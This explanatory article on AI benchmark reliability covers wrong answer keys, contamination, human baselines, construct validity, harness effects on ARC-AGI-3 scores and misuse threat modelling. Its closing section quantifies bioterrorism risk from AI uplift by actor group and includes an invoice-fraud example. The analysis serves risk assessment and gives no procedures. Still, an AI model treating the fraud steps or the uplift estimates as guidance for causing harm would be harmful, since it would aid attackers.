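Another question was about how long a single-dose ampoule, a small sealed container of medicine, stays usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant US pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials only, and an independent expert agreed that the right answer was to use the ampoule immediately. A misleading slide from a public presentation suggests one hour, and AI research tools that find the slide often give that answer. A model can therefore earn the point by repeating the slide's error, which may also have misled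 the question's writer.

A question about what adult snakeflies eat is less clear-cut. The keyed answer was nectar, based on several papers the question's writer had in mind. FutureHouse couldn't find those papers but accepted that a record of adults eating nectar might exist, which would make the key technically right. But reviewers had instructions to look for questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer", and this question hardly meets that standard.

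Phan and colleagues responded with their own reviews, in which experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18 per cent of questions in a biology, chemistry and health subset, and on 15.4 per cent overall. The 18 per cent would have been 25, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. They also argued that experts disagree about as often on other difficult benchmarks, and that physicians frequently disagree about complex health topics.

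The number of objections required to flag a question makes a large difference. Suppose three reviewers look at each question, and each of them wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the sound ones. If one objection is enough, they flag 14 per cent of the sound questions by mistake (1 − 0.95³). If two must object, they flag less than 1 per cent. But if each reviewer notices half of the wrong answer keys, one objection is enough to catch 88 per cent of them, while requiring two objections catches only 50 per cent. Neither 18 nor 25 per cent is therefore the definitive error rate. The argument about physicians is weaker, because an exam that accepts only one answer needs questions on which experts agree, even if they may well disagree often.

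The two organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam had already offered rewards for reporting errors. One of them, Scale AI, asks in *Humanity's Last Exam Results* for reports of major errors in the questions and answers rather than typing mistakes. Phan and colleagues have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version that changes over time. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its own checks.

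In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked the entire exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, the team compared the answer keys with repeated attempts by several leading models, and a further group of experts made the decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. For those that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and other experts settled on a final version. This added another 1,143 questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, in some cases because experts disagreed or because the question needed specialist knowledge the team lacked.

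Ten of the 19 types of defect that Zhai and colleagues list concern the worked solution, which is not used in marking, so it doesn't follow that nearly three quarters of the keys were wrong. The change in scores is a better guide to how many items had a faulty question or answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been faulty. If those items account for the whole gain, they make up roughly 18 per cent (7/40) to 33 per cent (10/30) of the exam. The makers' own figure for the whole exam is 15.4 per cent, slightly below that range.

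However, using models to look for errors can leave a wrong key undetected. The key stands out when several models confidently agree on a different answer, but not when they share the writer's mistake, as with the ampoule. A benchmark corrected this way may therefore lose more of the errors that lower models' scores than of those that raise them. Zhai and colleagues reduce the problem by having experts make the final decision, but the experts still saw the models' answers.

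FrontierMath had more errors than Epoch AI expected. When it published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems and assumed 10 per cent to be cautious. Its update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent. Across all four tiers, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12.

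Not all of these were necessarily wrong keys, and some of the errors may not have affected any score, but the known errors were a very poor guide to the total. Epoch AI had used its 10 per cent figure to estimate how many of the unsolved problems were truly beyond the models of the time. Wrong keys are more common among unsolved problems for the same reason that they are more common among questions selected to defeat models, so some of the problems that looked too hard may have had wrong keys.

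### What wrong keys do to the highest possible score

If a fraction *w* of the keys is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − *w*. On a test of 200 items with 24 wrong keys, that is 88 per cent. For a system that solves a fraction *a* of the sound items and matches a fraction *m* of the wrong keys,

score = *a*(1 − *w*) + *mw*

If 12 per cent of the keys are wrong and no wrong answer happens to match a wrong key, a system that can solve 90 per cent of such problems scores 79, and one that can solve 80 per cent scores 70. The wrong keys lower both scores and bring them slightly closer together. They can also hide the fact that a benchmark is saturated. If the best models all stall at 88 per cent, a reader may think that the last 12 per cent of the problems are very hard, when the keys to those problems are wrong.

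### How much of a score is luck

Even with a perfect key, a different selection of questions would have produced a somewhat different score. If the items are a random sample of the problems that the benchmark stands for, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* items is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that. For a score of 62 per cent on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/200) = 0.034, or 3.4 points, and the margin is 6.7 points either way. GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is about this size. The corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43 problems, so its margins are more than twice as wide:

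| Score | Margin with 200 items | Margin with 43 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ± 6.9 points | ± 14.9 points |
| 62% | ± 6.7 points | ± 14.5 points |
| 90% | ± 4.2 points | ± 9.0 points |

The formula is unreliable for scores close to 0 or 100 per cent. For example, a system that solves 42 of 43 problems scores 98 per cent, and the formula gives a margin that extends past 100 per cent. The Wilson interval, a better method for such cases, gives a plausible range of about 88 to just under 100 per cent.

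Repeating a test is no substitute for adding questions to it. Twenty runs on the same 43 problems average out the luck of single attempts, but the system has still been tested on only 43 problems.

Two systems can be compared more precisely because they take the same test. Suppose one system gets 124 of 200 items right and another gets 132, a difference of 4 percentage points. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be 4.8 points. But if both were right or both were wrong on 180 items, only the first was right on 6, and only the second was right on 14, then only those last 20 items affect the comparison, and the standard error falls to 2.2 points. The second system is probably better, although a gap of this size could still be chance.

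A larger test reduces sampling error but not the error from wrong answer keys. GPT-5 scored 25.3 per cent, plus or minus 1.7, on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. That margin matches the formula and covers only sampling error. The corrections by Zhai and colleagues moved the average score by several times that margin.

### Has the system seen the answers?

Test questions can end up in training data (contamination) without anybody trying to cheat, because people discuss difficult questions on forums and quote them in papers, and developers collect those pages along with the rest of the web. The *Nature* version of Humanity's Last Exam lists models released after the exam in a separate group, because their developers had access to the questions. OpenAI's o1, released before the exam, scored 8.0 per cent, and GPT-5, released after it, scored 25.3 per cent. Scores on the public questions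 alone can't show how much of the increase, if any, came from exposure to them.

A developer can search its training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test items. This finds exact copies but can miss translations and paraphrases. Some benchmark makers also put a unique random string, called a canary, in their files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was almost certainly trained on those files.

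Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in the model's answers. One method is to change the numbers in a question. If the ramp is 2.4 m high instead of 1.8, the block slides 8.0 m, and a model that still answers 6.0 has probably memorised the original. Another is to compare scores on public questions with scores on private ones of the same difficulty. If a model gets 80 per cent on 200 public questions and 70 per cent on 200 private ones, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 4.3 points, which is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong. With only 43 questions in each set, the standard error would be 9.3 points and the same gap would be weak evidence.

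Wrong answer keys can help show whether a model has seen the answers, because skill can't explain why a model would match a misprint. If the key for the ramp problem read 60.7 by accident and a model gave exactly that answer, it must have seen the key. The evidence is much weaker when the model could have made the same error without seeing the key. A model that gives one hour for the ampoule may have memorised the exam, or it may have found the same misleading slide.

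A system with web access can also look up a published question during the test. Testers can block the sites that host the answers and read the system's search log. As with the other methods, finding nothing doesn't prove that the system had never seen the answers.

### What makes a human baseline fair

Reports of new models often compare the models' scores with those of people, and the result depends heavily on which people were tested. On GPQA, a model that scores 50 per cent is well above the skilled outsiders, who scored 34, and well below the experts, who scored 65. The same score could therefore be accurately described as better or worse than that of humans with doctorates. In PHYBench, the comparison group was mostly olympiad-level physics students, so a model that matches them has done much better than an average physics student would.

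Human baselines also depend on how much time people are given. According to Epoch AI, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A mathematician who has one hour per problem will fail many that she could have solved with more time, so her score will reflect her speed more than her mathematical ability. Giving people enough time is expensive, which helps explain why the hardest benchmarks often have no proper human baseline. If three experts each spent eight hours on each of the 43 Tier 4 problems, they would work 1,032 hours in total, which would cost about $103,000 at $100 an hour.

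People in a human baseline should also have the same tools as the model, unless the difference is deliberate. Letting a model run code on a FrontierMath problem while the mathematician works by hand would make the comparison unfair. In GPQA, people answering questions outside their field could not use AI assistants, because their scores would then have partly measured the assistant.

Human baselines also depend on effort, because a volunteer, unlike a model, may get bored halfway through a long test and start to guess. Rein and colleagues paid both experts and non-experts bonuses for correct answers. Without such payments, a low score could mean that people gave up early, which would make the answers look harder to find by searching than they are.

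The human baseline should come from different people than those whose results were used to select the questions. GPQA chose its Diamond questions using the results of the same experts and outsiders who provided the baseline, so the experts were bound to score very high on them and the outsiders very low. A fair baseline for Diamond needs new people, and enough of them, because adding questions can't make up for having too few people. If experts' scores typically differ from the average by 15 points, the average of five experts has a standard error of 15/√5, or about 7 points, however long the test is.

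It is hard to say who should provide the human baseline for Humanity's Last Exam. It covers more than a hundred subjects, and nobody is an expert in all of them. The writer of each question scores 100 per cent on it by definition. The closest thing to an expert score may be how often other specialists accept the official answer, which is about 85 per cent of the time on the makers' own figures. But those specialists were reviewing answers, which is usually much easier than finding them.

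## What ability does a score measure?

Even if a benchmark's answer key is correct and no model has seen its questions, it may measure something other than the ability in its title. Suppose all 200 physics problems resemble the one about the block on the ramp. A model that has mastered one kind of energy calculation could score 95 per cent and still be unable to work out the current in a simple circuit.

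A benchmark lacks construct validity when its score doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure. The concept comes from psychology. Psychologists can't check a personality test against the personality itself, so they collect indirect evidence that the test measures what they think it does. Benchmarks for abilities such as "scientific reasoning" in AI models have the same problem, because nobody can check a score against the ability itself.

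### Four kinds of evidence

Bean and colleagues list several forms of construct validity, of which four matter most for science benchmarks.

A test has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of its subject, so a physics test made only of ramp problems lacks it. Gaps in coverage can be hard to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The competition's writers chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on those questions are a poor guide to how well a model handles larger numbers.

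A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast performance on something else. For example, a chemistry test has it if the models that score highest also find the most mistakes in students' lab reports. Checking this takes a second set of results, from the lab reports, which is usually more expensive to collect than the test scores.

Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability agree. If two teams independently write genetics tests, a model that does well on one should do well on the other. Discriminant validity means that a test agrees less with tests of other abilities. If each genetics question comes with a long passage of text, and the test ranks models exactly as a reading test does, it may be measuring reading. Two genetics tests with this flaw could still agree with each other, so their agreement alone is weak evidence that they measure knowledge of genetics.

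### How often benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. That count is generous, because it includes articles whose authors only argued that their design was closer to what users want. About a third (35.2 per cent) compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar.

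Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot tell directly whether a three-point lead reflects ability or chance.

Many of the articles were also vague about what they were measuring. About 78 per cent defined it, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

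These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so they don't cover newer tests such as CritPt and FrontierScience.

### Do "knowledge" and "reasoning" tests rank models differently?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested directly for convergence and discrimination by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks were about capability and 39 were about safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. The models ranged from very small open ones to commercial systems such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o1.

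The researchers first grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. "Reasoning" includes school mathematics problems and logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, while "knowledge" includes medical exam questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then dropped four benchmarks for being saturated and four because the scores depended too much on answer format, which left 48 for the analysis. One of those dropped over answer format told models to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 items had two-word answers, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

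To compare two benchmarks, Desai and colleagues ranked the models on each and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on a physics test and B, A, C, E, D on a chemistry test. Four of them have moved by one place, and the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

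With *n* = 5 models, this gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Excluding summarisation, which did stand apart, the average correlation between capability benchmarks for the same concept was equal, to two decimal places, to the average between benchmarks for different concepts. If "knowledge" and "reasoning" were separate abilities, two reasoning tests should agree more closely with each other than with a knowledge test. The capability tests therefore agree with each other but hardly distinguish one ability from another.

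The average correlation between benchmarks of the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks, so two tests of "bias" might rank models quite differently. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts.

They also found individual benchmarks whose label looks wrong. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question about a man and a woman who both go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy scores on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ was the only one of the study's bias benchmarks that OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5.

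### Looking at single items

Two models can both score 62 per cent and get different questions right, which a ranking by total score would miss. Desai and colleagues therefore also used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the chance that a particular model answers a particular item correctly. In its simplest form, the one-parameter model, that chance is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

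where *θ* is the ability of the model and *b* is the difficulty of the item. If they are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If the ability is one unit above the difficulty it is 73 per cent, and if it is one unit below it is 27 per cent. Nobody has to judge the difficulty in advance, because the researchers estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

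The formula can also help show whether two tests measure different things. For a physics test and a chemistry test, one version of the analysis gives each model a single *θ* for both, and the other gives it a separate *θ* for each. Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted both versions to the rest, and compared how well they predicted the hidden ones. If some models are good at physics and poor at chemistry, the version with two abilities should predict noticeably better.

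The AUC measures how well the formula predicts which answers are right. It is the chance that the formula rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| One knowledge test and one reasoning test | 0.011 |
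| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Treating knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities improved the AUC by only about one percentage point, less than the gain from giving a model separate abilities for two different reasoning tests. On this evidence, the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" are of very little use for predicting how a model's answers will differ between tests.

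The last row is a check that the method can detect a difference at all. Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so models that score well on one test tend to score badly on the other. But this is an easy case, because a single ability can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. A subtler split, such as one between physics and chemistry, could be harder to detect.

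The one-parameter model also has no term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. A fuller version, the three-parameter model, adds a guessing rate *c* and a number *α* for how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones:

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *b*)))

If a model's ability is two units below the difficulty of a four-choice item, the simple formula gives it a 12 per cent chance of success. The fuller formula, with *c* = 0.25 and *α* = 1, gives 34 per cent. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their item response models don't suit every benchmark, and they treat the results as a reason to examine a test more closely, not as a final judgment of it.

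The test setup may matter more. On multiple-choice questions, models could write at most five tokens, so a model that normally writes out its steps had no room to do so. A logic puzzle may then partly test quick recall, which could make reasoning tests look more like knowledge tests than they would in ordinary use.

### The effect of answer format

Scores can also agree because two tests have the same format. Psychologists check for this by measuring each of several abilities with the same set of methods. For example, a researcher could write a physics test and a chemistry test, each in a multiple-choice and a free-response version. If the scores measure the subjects, scores on the two physics versions should agree most closely. If multiple-choice physics scores agree more closely with multiple-choice chemistry scores than with free-response physics scores, the scores depend more on format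 than on subject.

Desai and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal benchmarks, which came in three formats: multiple choice, free response with an exact answer key, and free response marked by another AI model. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks, based on whether the two share a format and whether they share a concept. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, so format was about twice as strong a predictor.

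This result is at best suggestive for science tests. The tests marked by an AI model differed most clearly from the rest, while multiple-choice and exact-answer tests were not cleanly separable. All the AI-marked tests in the comparison measured refusal, so a real difference between refusing requests and solving problems could look like an effect of format. The best evidence against that explanation is a single multiple-choice refusal test, whose rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests.

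Benchmark makers often don't check whether the required answer format affects scores, though this is easy to do. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 per cent of benchmarks require answers in a structured format, which can be difficult in itself. They suggest testing formatting separately, or letting the model try again when only the format was wrong.

### One general ability, or just bigger models?

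Knowledge and reasoning tests may also agree so well because scores on both rise with some third factor. For example, shoe size correlates strongly with spelling ability across children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, even though shoe size doesn't measure spelling ability. Among children who are all exactly ten, the correlation would almost disappear.

Something similar may be true of AI models. Larger models with more training tend to do better at nearly everything, so tests of quite different abilities can rank them in the same order. Desai and colleagues say their analysis doesn't account for a single general ability that may drive performance on many benchmarks. They repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and later ones, and capability concepts were equally hard to tell apart in both groups. But each group contained both small and large models,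 so this doesn't rule out a general ability as the explanation.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis at Oxford, tries to separate a model's size from its ability. It uses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted from each score what the model's size would predict, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between sets, but a good deal remains.

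The thesis also uses factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus an error specific to that test:

score on test *i* = *w*₁ᵢ × ability 1 + *w*₂ᵢ × ability 2 + … + errorᵢ

A computer searches for the abilities, called factors, and the weights that best reproduce the correlations between tests. If one factor has large weights on every test, it looks like a general ability. Kearns found one that accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tests shared. The thesis also reviews an earlier analysis of 591 models, in which Ilić and Gignac found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability".

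Kearns argues that this factor is largely a proxy for model size. When he let size influence the abilities, and let scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, three smaller factors replaced the dominant one, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the common variation. The first had its largest weights on simple tasks such as counting objects, and the third on puzzles with many steps.

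However, the S-shaped curve produced nearly the same three factors (41, 37 and 14 per cent) when Kearns left size out, so the curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the general factor. Size also accounted for a little less than half of the differences between models on the original factor, leaving the rest to other causes, such as better training data. Kearns's approach predicted scores on unseen puzzles somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is more convincing, although many of the 4,395 models are close variants of one another and so provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

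A model's score on one test is strong evidence of its likely scores on others, and much weaker evidence of any special talent. This is true whether the common factor is size, training or some truly general ability, so for most purposes the distinction doesn't matter much.

### What a physics score is evidence of

Desai and colleagues used no benchmark that was about physics alone, so applying their findings to a physics score requires some extrapolation. Even if physics tests behave like the others and correlate with law or medicine tests, a score of 62 per cent is still good evidence that the model can solve about that share of similar problems.

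The score is much weaker evidence that the model is good at physics in particular. To judge that, we need to know what physics score to expect given the model's results in other subjects. Suppose that, across many models, the physics score is typically 4 points below the average of the other tests. A model that averages 70 elsewhere and scores 66 in physics is then a good model with no particular strength in physics. If another model with the same average scores 80 in physics, the extra 14 points need a specific explanation, perhaps extra training on physics or leaked questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that future work make a similar correction by removing from each benchmark the part that the main common dimension predicts.

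A rise in the physics score is likewise hard to attribute to physics ability alone. If a new model scores 80 per cent where its predecessor scored 62, it has probably improved at chemistry and biology too, including in areas that nobody tested. A general science benchmark is therefore a useful early sign of broad progress, but a poor guide to which abilities have changed. This pattern could also not hold for a model with unusual training. For example, heavy training on physics olympiad problems might raise a model's physics score without improving its chemistry.

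A correlation between two tests also reflects how the models rank, not how well they score. Ten models might rank in the same order on a school physics test and a set of research problems, even if all ten score above 90 per cent on the first and below 10 per cent on the second. A correlation between an easy test and a hard one is therefore no reason to think that a model that passes the easy one can pass the hard one.

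### The same model with two scores

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model had scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to find out by trial and error what the goal is and how the game works, and the score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people.

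With the Standard harness, a model keeps only its own written notes from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize tested six levels of effort in both harnesses:

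| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the model scored 36 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, and the run cost about a third less. Even with effort set to "none", the model did far better in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Effort hardly seems to matter in the Provider Adapter, but every score there was above 96 per cent, which left little room for improvement.

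Which of the two scores better measures the model's ability depends on the claim. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. But a score from this harness partly measures how well a model takes notes. The higher score is more relevant to claims about what GPT-6 Astra can do when somebody sets it up well. Even that score covers only games with fixed rules and definite goals, which ARC Prize says do not represent the complexity of the real world.

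It is a mistake to compare two models using scores from different harnesses. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The improvement is still very large, but the reports made it look 37 points larger.

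### When does a low score show a lack of ability?

A model may fail an item it is able to solve, as the ramp problem showed. We can therefore treat a low score as an upper limit on ability only if we assume that no reasonable change to the setup would raise it much.

This assumption failed badly for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's poor results to two settings in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from the beginning. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later results for GPT-6 Astra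 are consistent with this finding.

Refusals can hide ability as well. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions they asked. They counted refusals as wrong, so the model could not have scored above 33.4 per cent, however much it knew. That low score may be useful evidence of how the model behaves with ordinary users, but it is almost no evidence of what somebody could get out of the model after getting around the refusals.

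Testers can make a low score more informative by reading the failed attempts, to see whether the model misunderstood the problem or just lost its notes, and by counting refusals separately. They can also give the model more attempts, better tools and more time until the score stops rising. If the model still fails after a serious effort, the low score is reasonably good evidence that it lacks the ability, at least with the tools that exist at the time. OpenAI changed the two settings without changing GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so testers may need to repeat these steps when better harnesses appear, even if nobody has retrained the model.

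## What does a threat model ask that a benchmark does not?

Even if testers have taken all these steps and are confident that a model gives good advice on failed laboratory work, they still don't know who would use the advice, what else that person would need, or whether anybody would try to do harm with it. An analyst building a threat model has to answer those questions, and much of the evidence, such as crime records, interviews with laboratory scientists and studies of past attacks, comes from outside AI research.

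### The parts of a threat model

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, recommends writing threat profiles before training a model. A profile names the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, given people's motives, the barriers in their way and the tools they already have.

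These recommendations amount to about eight parts. Take a swindler who emails false invoices to small companies:

- Actor: a man who works alone and has never worked in accounts, and the number of others like him.
- Intent: he wants money and is willing to send such emails every week.
- Resources: a laptop, $500 and his evenings.
- Steps: find out who supplies a company, write a convincing invoice, get somebody to pay it, and move the money before the bank notices.
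- Obstacles: he writes poor English and doesn't know what the supplier's invoices look like.
- Existing defences: the company requires a second signature on large payments, and the bank checks for fraud.
- Baseline without AI: 2 in every 1,000 emails lead to a payment.
- Severity: the average victim loses $4,000.

An AI model that writes fluent English removes one of the obstacles, but the second signature is still required. NIST likewise says that for more serious harms, existing controls on physical materials may matter much more than the model does.

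*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) breaks an actor's resources down into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A chatbot can make up for a lack of knowledge much more easily than for a lack of money or premises.

Developers don't always set out the steps in this much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, gives Meta 50 per cent for how precisely it defines its threat modelling method and suggests that Meta identify the individual steps on each path to harm.

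The choice of baseline can also change the estimate of how much risk a model adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from attackers who get no significant benefit from AI, and estimates how much the risk grows if all of them make full use of it. NIST's baseline includes existing AI models among the tools an actor already has. Suppose 2 in 1,000 emails lead to a payment without AI, 6 with last year's model and 7 with this year's. The new model adds 5 payments per 1,000 emails compared with no AI, but only 1 compared with last year's model. The smaller figure is more relevant to deciding whether to release the new model. But if every developer looks only at the increase over the previous model, the total risk can grow a great deal without any single release looking dangerous.

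The table compares a threat model with a benchmark.

| | Benchmark | Threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | A system's answers to a fixed set of items | An actor's attempts to cause a particular harm |
| Comparison | The answer key, other systems, or people taking the same test | The same actor without the system |
| Unit | Percentage of items correct | Chance of the harm per year, or expected deaths or losses per year |

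### How the steps combine

In the burglary example, an attempt's chance of success was the product of the chances of its steps. This is one reason complicated plots so often fail, since ten steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time give an overall chance of only 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰).

Multiplying the average success rates for each step can give a badly wrong answer, though, if the same people tend to succeed at every step. Imagine 100 swindlers, of whom 10 are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90 per cent of the time, while the other 90 succeed at each step 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 18 per cent per step, and multiplying 0.18 by 0.18 gives about 3 per cent. But 9 per cent of attempts succeed (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²), and skilled swindlers make 90 per cent of those successful attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) deals with this by estimating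 the steps separately for each level of actor.

The same paper warns that multiplication also understates the risk when an actor has several routes past an obstacle. If the swindler has a 5 per cent chance of persuading a company by email and an independent 3 per cent chance by telephone, his chance of succeeding by at least one route is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 8 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent an analyst would estimate from email alone.

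### One kind of advice, three users

NIST points out that one capability can call for several threat profiles, because a criminal group and a state would use it differently. An example is troubleshooting laboratory work, where a researcher describes a failed experiment and gets suggestions from a model about what went wrong and what to try next.

Good advice could in principle help an untrained person most, because his baseline is near zero, but he may never get far enough to need it. If he does, he has to describe what happened without knowing which details matter, and he can't easily tell a good suggestion from a bad one. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, and the research organisation RAND studied novices' conversations with AI models from a laboratory trial. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, the models often gave wrong advice, so the novices faced that problem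 as well as their own lack of tacit knowledge.

A trained scientist knows what to ask and will notice many of the mistakes. She could probably have solved the problem herself eventually, so the advice mainly saves her time, although it may also help her complete a procedure from outside her specialty. OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model is consistent with this. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI thought the model could help experts with some of the planning but could not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because it could not replace hands-on skill.

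A state programme can employ specialists in every procedure it needs, so a chatbot's advice on routine failures is unlikely to decide whether it succeeds. A state's intent depends on political decisions and fear of retaliation, and a chatbot doesn't change either much. A tool that made new discoveries could matter more, because it might make the harm more severe. According to a New York Times analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, models trained directly on biological data are a greater danger than today's chatbots. The analysis also mentions requests about pathogens to Anthropic's models that seem to have come from state laboratories, so states may at least be trying out chatbots.

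### A worked example with six parameters

Righetti (2025), who works at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, tries to quantify a whole threat model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In his scenario, one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation try to cause an epidemic, defined as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose these actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. States, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person need separate threat models, so he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

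His estimate is a product of six parameters:

expected deaths per year = number of people × share able to do the laboratory work × share who also overcome the practical obstacles × share who try in a given year × chance that an attack spreads × deaths if it does

The practical obstacles include setting up somewhere to work and avoiding detection. (Righetti's summary tables label this parameter as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

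He compares the present with a future in which AI systems have passed two tests. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI help enables an additional 10 per cent of science graduates to complete a difficult laboratory procedure within three months. In the other, graduates with AI help write plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory, with an average of 7 points out of 9. No safeguards are in place in this scenario. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for the AI scenario:

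| | People with doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |

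In both scenarios, an attack has a 20 per cent chance of spreading, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

The third row doesn't change, even though the AI systems in the scenario are good at planning, because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. AI would help people with the practical obstacles, but the people who needed AI to get through the laboratory work would be less capable on average than those who manage it today.

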